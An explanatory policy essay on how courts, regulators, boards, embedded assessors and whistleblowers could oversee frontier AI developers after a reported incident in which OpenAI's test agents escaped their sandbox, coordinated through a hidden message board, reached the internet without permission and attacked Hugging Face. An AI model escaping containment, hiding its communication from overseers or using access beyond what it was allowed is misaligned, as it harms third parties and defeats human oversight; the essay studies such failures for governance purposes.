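But American courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after barges sank in a storm, the tugboat owner argued that tugs generally didn't carry radios that could receive weather reports. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner because radios were cheap and useful, and wrote that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution. That case concerned negligence, not nuisance or unfair competition, but a California judge could easily reason the same way about monitoring software that OpenAI already owned and used elsewhere.

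OpenAI has also weakened this defense itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. That request makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the precaution is impractical, though it can still argue that it learned this only from the attack.

### Why the state used older laws

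SB 53 and the 2025 memorandum with OpenAI don't appear on the complaint's title page or in its introduction. SB 53 might still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. But the general laws were probably easier to use.

The state had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it would have had difficulty suing OpenAI for failing to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. SB 53 lets the state seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had shown how long people can argue about such wording. Even if the state won that argument, it could get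 only a civil penalty under SB 53, and Bonta wanted a court to order changes.

The memorandum is a worse fit because it mostly concerns who at OpenAI can make safety decisions and what they must consider. The state would have to show, for example, that the company had kept the Safety and Security Committee from using its powers. A case based on the memorandum would also draw attention to the deal Bonta himself made, which EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, had asked him in May to reopen.

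General law therefore gave the state more freedom, but it gives developers less guidance than SB 53 does. "Unfair" is at least as vague as "adequate", and a safety team can't look up which experiments count as a public nuisance. California wrote SB 53 to make its expectations clearer to developers, but the laws it used in its first big case would have applied without SB 53.

The suit weighs against one explanation for vague laws, that a state may avoid firm demands because it depends on the companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, though suing may have been easier for him than setting a hard limit would be for legislators, because he can still settle.

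### How long the case could take

California moved quickly by its own standards. It served a subpoena around October 1 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later, four months after the attack. After 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, confirmed a large data breach in October 2023, the state didn't sue until May 2026, when the company had a new name and was in bankruptcy court.

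The 23andMe suit also shows how lawyers make a vague duty specific. The law required "reasonable" security. The state argues that the company's security staff knew hackers had stolen passwords from a partner site, yet never checked whether 23andMe customers were reusing them. A known danger and a simple precaution that nobody took are easier to explain to a judge than a general theory of good security. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent is the decision on June 27 to let the test continue after staff had found the agents' message board.

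Getting a result takes longer. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which covers several consumer cases, describes one against MV Realty, a company that had tied homeowners to 40-year agreements. The state sued in December 2023, won a preliminary order nine months later and settled just before trial, 29 months after suing. At the same pace, a preliminary order against OpenAI would come in August 2027 and a settlement in April 2029. A developer that releases two models a year would release about five between the suit and the settlement.

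The case had made no visible progress by November 22, when Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. A settlement would probably bring changes sooner but keep many of those documents secret. It would also leave other developers without a ruling on what the law requires, although its terms might become an informal standard.

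A court order would reduce the vagueness most, because a judge who might later punish OpenAI for disobeying has to tell it fairly exactly what to do, such as monitor every test in which a model uses tools. The order would replace part of a standard with a rule, but it would bind only OpenAI and could become outdated as quickly as any other rule.

#### Other states and private groups

Other states are using the same kind of general law. On August 4, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was "secure and isolated" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The group wanted OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). This would put the burden of proof on the company,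 unlike at NASA before the Challenger launch. The letter couldn't compel OpenAI to act, but Alabama also issued a subpoena that month.

Nonprofits have tried to stop development more broadly. Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California did and asked for a pause in further AI development, according to the Russian trade site Sostav, which cites MediaPost. Private groups usually have to show that the defendant has injured them or is about to, so courts may be less likely to hear their arguments than a state's.

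### Europe and the Federal Trade Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models without going to court first. It can demand documents and information and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disagrees has to challenge the Commission in court.

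The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information, up to the same maximum as for a breach of the safety duties. The conduct California complained about, involving blog posts and redacted messages, would be a separate offense under the Act. To fine a developer for a safety failure, the Commission must find that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. When the duty is to have "adequate" protection, the Commission must still decide what was adequate, but it can use the Code of Practice and the developer's own risk criteria to do so.

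The Hugging Face attack would be a difficult first case because it happened three weeks before the Commission's powers began. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether this exclusion applies, because one of the models in the attack was already public, another wasn't, and OpenAI intended the test to be isolated from the real world.

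European enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 under a different law, which covers online platforms, and issued its first fine two years later. A request for information is much quicker, and it may change a company's behavior before any fine because someone at the company has to sign the answer.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the whole industry, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026. Detrow and Myrow say the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that it started before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years.

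The FTC enforces another general law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. An attack on another company fits the unfairness test poorly, because the injured company wasn't OpenAI's customer and the injury to ordinary consumers is hard to identify.

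The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. An initial order does little to deter a company that expects to be caught only once, but it turns a vague ban into specific duties the FTC can later enforce.

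### Suing the directors

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee a company. Most large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where these cases follow a 1996 decision called *Caremark*. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered usually goes to the company. They must prove that directors either made no real effort to set up a system for learning about the company's main legal risks, or had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so poor judgment isn't enough.

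Plaintiffs rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical", as food safety is for a company that makes only ice cream.

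Two years later, another Delaware judge applied this to Boeing. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly, and after the first 737 MAX crash, it treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with aviation safety experience.

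At a frontier developer, catastrophic risk is probably mission critical. OpenAI's directors would still have a good defense to a claim that they set up no oversight system, because they have a Safety and Security Committee that has delayed models. A plaintiff would have to argue that the committee couldn't really monitor anything without a staff, which is a criticism of the system's quality, not proof that it was a sham.

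The second kind of claim depends on which warnings reached the board. OpenAI says that even the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board, so the directors probably didn't either, which would make it hard to accuse them of ignoring a warning. But directors who now know about more than 80 losses of control would find it harder to explain doing nothing before the next one.

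*Caremark* can also let shareholders hold directors to a vague statute without a regulator. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for taking large but legal business risks. A board that knowingly accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster may therefore be safe from liability to shareholders if no law forbids the risk. But SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework, so a board that ignores repeated breaches is ignoring lawbreaking, the traditional subject of a *Caremark* claim.

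Shareholders may have less reason to sue over AI than over aircraft. Boeing lost billions of dollars when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but an attack that mostly hurts another company may cost an AI developer's shareholders little, and a lawsuit on the developer's behalf can recover only the developer's losses. If OpenAI goes ahead with its stock market listing, more people will be able to bring such a suit, and a sudden fall in the share price would give them a reason to.

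### Who feels the consequences

The routes differ most in who has to answer for the failure. The times in the table come from the cases above and are only a rough guide to how long a case about AI would take.

| Route | What the plaintiff or regulator must prove | Speed | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general laws | A misleading, unfair or unlawful practice, or an unreasonable danger to the public | Suit after four months, and perhaps more than two years to a settlement | OpenAI's company and foundation, with room to add others |
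| European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act | Information requests at any time, but perhaps two years to a fine | The company |
| FTC | A misleading claim that matters to customers, or a substantial injury they couldn't avoid | Often years, with large penalties only after a second offense | The company, and sometimes its chief executive |
| *Caremark* suit | Bad faith in setting up oversight or responding to warnings | For Boeing, two and a half years from the second crash to a ruling that the case could proceed | Directors and senior officers |

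Some plaintiffs try to hold executives personally responsible. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. California's suit names no executives so far, though it lists 100 unnamed defendants whom the state could identify later. In the MV Realty settlement, the chief executive and chief operating officer accepted a five-year ban on licensed real estate business in the state.

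The head of a safety team could also be sued. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers as well as directors have a duty of oversight, though usually only within their own area. A head of safety might therefore be liable for deliberately keeping serious warnings from the board. Passing those warnings on would protect them fairly well.

Ordinary testers are very unlikely to be sued, but their notes and messages become evidence. This could make a team more careful, or it could stop people from writing down their doubts. A company lawyer might advise staff to raise worrying results by phone. A manager who wants honest reports would have to tell staff to put those results in writing, and stand by that instruction when the company is sued.

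In the invented case, it matters who receives the two worried testers' objection. If they tell only their manager and the model later causes harm, the directors can say they didn't know. If the board receives the objection in writing before the launch and ignores it, a future plaintiff has some evidence that the directors acted in bad faith. The testers still couldn't stop the release, but the directors would have a personal reason to ask for another week.

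## How overseers find out what a company is doing

Directors and attorneys general can act only on problems they know about. In a 1984 paper on how Congress supervises federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of finding problems. With "police patrols", the overseer regularly examines a sample of an agency's work and looks for violations. With "fire alarms", the overseer gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency and complain, then investigates their complaints.

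McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to rely mostly on complaints. Inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that harm nobody, whereas complaints direct legislators to the decisions voters care about, and other people do most of the searching. Complaints also help when a mandate is vague. Legislators who have asked for "adequate" safety may not know what counts as a violation until someone objects to a particular decision, and they can then clarify what they meant.

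A complaint system needs someone who sees the problem, recognizes it and can safely report it. People who lose a government benefit know they have lost it. But when OpenAI's staff saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, outsiders didn't know, so any complaint would have had to come from an employee. Routine inspection doesn't require anyone to take the risk of coming forward, but the inspectors have to understand the work, see it as it normally happens, and be independent of the company.

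Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, and ten of them reveal a serious weakness that managers set aside. An inspector who reads 100 test records at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the ten, and reading 1,000 raises that to 65 percent. An employee who knows about the weakness could direct her to one of those records. But if four employees know and each has a 10 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is only 34 percent. If better protection raised each employee's chance to 30 percent, the chance of at least one speaking up would rise to 76 percent. These figures assume that the employees decide independently, but fear tends to spread, so one public dismissal could silence all four.

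### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and published the results in 2013. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Each plant in the reformed system got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

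Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical distance between a plant and the average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

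Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly only under the new one, so their incentives probably mattered more than their skill or character. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Re-checking works well for pollution because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number. Nobody can re-measure whether a safeguard is "sufficient", but a second assessor could check whether monitoring software was running during a particular test, or whether the safety team ran every test it had listed. The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator could close them. An honest report about an American AI developer may embarrass the company, but it doesn't go to an official who can shut the company down.

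In a later experiment by the same four researchers, published in 2018, the regulator doubled visits to some plants and chose the extra ones at random, but compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors who chose for themselves went mostly to the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Inspectors of AI companies would therefore probably find more if they had tips from employees to follow, although some random checks would still be useful for finding problems nobody has reported.

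### Who chooses and pays assessors in AI

Frontier developers choose their own assessors, as Gujarat's plants did. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to the assessors' independence. Illinois's audit law will also let developers choose their auditors.

The comparison is less damaging on money. METR's *Featured Research* says the nonprofit takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and credits to run them. METR's *Updates* reports that it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has the money to keep operating if it displeases a developer.

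| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR's funders, with access and credits from the developer |
| Who re-checks the findings | Nobody routinely | Engineers, at some plants | Nobody routinely |

METR needs access from developers to do its work, and a developer can refuse to renew that access. An assessor that wants to be invited back might soften a finding even if the developer isn't paying it.

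Random assignment would be difficult for now because there are so few qualified assessors. Between March and November 2026, METR published at least six reviews of Anthropic's models or practices and three of OpenAI's. A state could start with two steps that don't require it to define adequate safety first. It could choose the assessor from an approved list and charge developers for the work, and it could have a second organization repeat a random part of each assessment.

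### Assessors inside the company

Until 2026, outside testers mostly examined a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. They could learn what the model could do, but not who at the company read the alarms or whether anyone acted on them. An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors permanently, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Nine days after these promises, the research organization GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a guide to how the arrangement could work, which draws on two early trials.

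In one of two trials of embedded assessment, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March testing how well the company monitored its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and noted that one would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed one problem within 24 hours. The other trial, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, required three times as many days at OpenAI as planned and about $400,000 in computing credits. Both trials were narrow, but Charnock and colleagues conclude that embedded assessment is feasible and valuable, and they expect its benefits to substantially outweigh its costs.

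Their guide contains seven questions about any such arrangement. The table compares their recommendations with Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on October 15, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, announced on November 16.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models secretly working against OpenAI |
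| How do they gather information? | The same systems, staff and documents as internal risk assessors | Roughly that, with three exceptions | Selected models, records and staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Indefinitely, under Amodei's promise | Four months |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra work after serious incidents | As the need arises | In two planned stages |
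| What terms protect them? | Agreed access, editorial control and protection from lawsuits | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI can't remove a finding simply for being unfavorable |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Their own assessments, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
| Who hears serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board | No route in press accounts | No route in press accounts |

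Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment because a developer's systems change quickly and findings soon go out of date. They also worry that a company that can choose when to invite assessors will wait until it expects good results. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear safety inspectors use, would reduce that problem, but an AI developer may need time to arrange secure access.

The recommendation on serious concerns is less demanding than the others. Charnock and colleagues think the worst unresolved problems should eventually go to a government body, but expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. If an assessor told the board about a danger and nothing happened, she could publish a report but couldn't make anyone act.

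Developers have reasonable objections to outside assessments. An assessor sees trade secrets and may later work for a competitor, which is why senior American bank examiners are restricted for one year from working for banks they have supervised. METR, an assessor, reported in 2026 that it had had two security incidents, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Assessors' findings may also end up in court. A federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a state suing an AI developer could ask for similar documents. A company that invites assessors therefore takes a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids, which is an argument for making assessments compulsory for all developers.

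#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly whether the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

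Only METR has these terms. CNA describes two lower tiers of assessors. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

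Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners have permanent desks at the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The agreement won't be properly tested until METR wants to publish something that could delay a valuable model.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, and the terms differ a lot. Apollo has a team of six. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models,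 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which led thezvi to compare the job to contract work.

In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved for the purpose. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

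Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This gives OpenAI some protection against rumors and misunderstandings. But some facts exist only in people's memories, such as whether a manager told a tester to stop asking questions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something or redacts evidence, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's main remedy in a dispute is therefore publicity, and even then readers may not learn what was withheld.

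Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors can't read OpenAI employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

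OpenAI replied that embedded assessments don't yet have standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

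The critics are right about the promise, since no employee works under these restrictions. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. But the agreements are better than OpenAI's previous arrangement. During a pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. Under the new terms, Apollo can at least tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

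The difference would matter to the two worried testers in the invented case. At a company with Anthropic's terms, they could mention their result to an assessor over lunch. Under the terms Apollo had at OpenAI, the company would hear about the conversation beforehand unless the testers were already on the approved list. The assessors also have a fixed set of claims to examine, so the result might fall outside their work.

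### Protection for people who complain

Employees are often the only people able to report a problem. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the main securities regulator. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting, since employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere.

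California's SB 53 offers no such reward, but it helps employees who sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected complaint contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses their internal reporting channel about their complaint.

SB 53 covers only staff who work on safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices a dangerous shortcut would have to rely on older California law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. SB 53 also lists the people an employee may tell: the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues who can investigate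 or fix the problem. The list doesn't include outside assessors or journalists.

Companies can also set up their own reporting channels, but employees have to trust them. When a law firm investigated Altman's 2023 dismissal, OpenAI employees had no confidential way to give it information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped contract terms that required employees to keep silent and let the company cancel their stock options. Altman said he wanted people to feel comfortable raising concerns.

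#### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, saying their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

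OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said it would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

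The researchers gave three separate accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had support from executives and board members.

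Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which the company had let her access for recruiting. She said she had already asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she opened the email by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny being the source of a news report about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. The researchers have an interest in a flattering account, and OpenAI has an interest in linking the dismissals to confidentiality rather than safety. The company may be holding back evidence that would justify its decision. An outside lawyer could examine that evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing private details. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could ask for such a review.

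The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say colleagues no longer know what they may discuss with outside experts. The rule against sharing "sensitive information" is itself a vague mandate, and employees now know they can be fired for breaking it. Those who aren't sure what they may say will probably tell assessors less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a list of topics that staff may discuss with assessors.

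SB 53 might protect Korbak's warnings to his superiors if he reasonably believed he was reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. It would be less help with his conversations with METR, because the statute doesn't list assessors among the people who can receive protected reports. Legislators who want embedded assessors to be effective could add them to that list.

### Better reporting inside the company

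Overseers who use outside assessors still need reporting from within the company. In a 2023 paper, Jonas Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function, a team independent of senior managers that reports directly to the board. It would check whether the company's risk management works as managers claim, and could also receive employees' complaints.

Directors mostly hear what managers choose to tell them, a problem internal auditors would address. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI's leaders approved a repair without knowing about the agents' message board. An auditor who routinely compared alarm records with the reports reaching senior staff might have noticed the omission. In other industries, the accounting researcher Matthew Ege found in 2015 that companies with more competent and independent internal auditors had less misconduct by managers.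 But this may be because well-run companies hire better auditors, and nobody has tested the idea at an AI developer. Internal auditing would also fail if the chief executive set the auditors' pay, for the reasons in Tirole's model of collusion.

Dedicated staff would help a board committee that can stop a release but lacks the time to study the evidence, as seems to be the case at OpenAI. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported in 2013 that large American banks with stronger, more independent risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans during it. They measured the risk managers' strength partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, a rough sign of the officer's influence. The study didn't isolate the effect of giving directors their own analysts, so it supports the general idea of dedicated staff more than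 any particular staff size.

Written reasons address the gradual loosening that NASA experienced. Lerner and Tetlock's research suggests that a team should write them before the decision, so that it doesn't just defend a choice it has already made. Outsiders can also check these documents. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, so it could see what the company's internal critics thought as well as its official conclusion.

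The reasons would be more useful if they included a probability. Suppose a safety team approves 20 releases and estimates a 5 percent chance of a serious incident for each. The team should expect one incident. If four happen, its estimates were almost certainly too optimistic, because four or more would occur less than 2 percent of the time if the estimates were right. A team that wrote only "acceptable" each time would have no estimate to compare with the outcome.

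If developers had to report near misses, overseers would learn about problems that haven't yet hurt anyone, which SB 53's incident reports mostly leave out. The airline industry learned the value of such reports from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

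In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. NASA receives the reports and removes names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has received more than two million reports. This shows that people will report if they feel safe, though it is harder to prove how many accidents the reports have prevented.

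AI developers could use something similar, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had models reach outside systems from test environments in 2026. It would work only for problems that somebody notices, and Anthropic didn't notice its break-ins at first. Developers would also want to know how the state might use their reports, because California is already citing OpenAI's own disclosures against the company in court. The aviation system protects a person who reports a mistake, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A state could likewise promise not to seek penalties for a near miss that a developer reports within a few days, but keep the right to sue if the developer lets it happen again.
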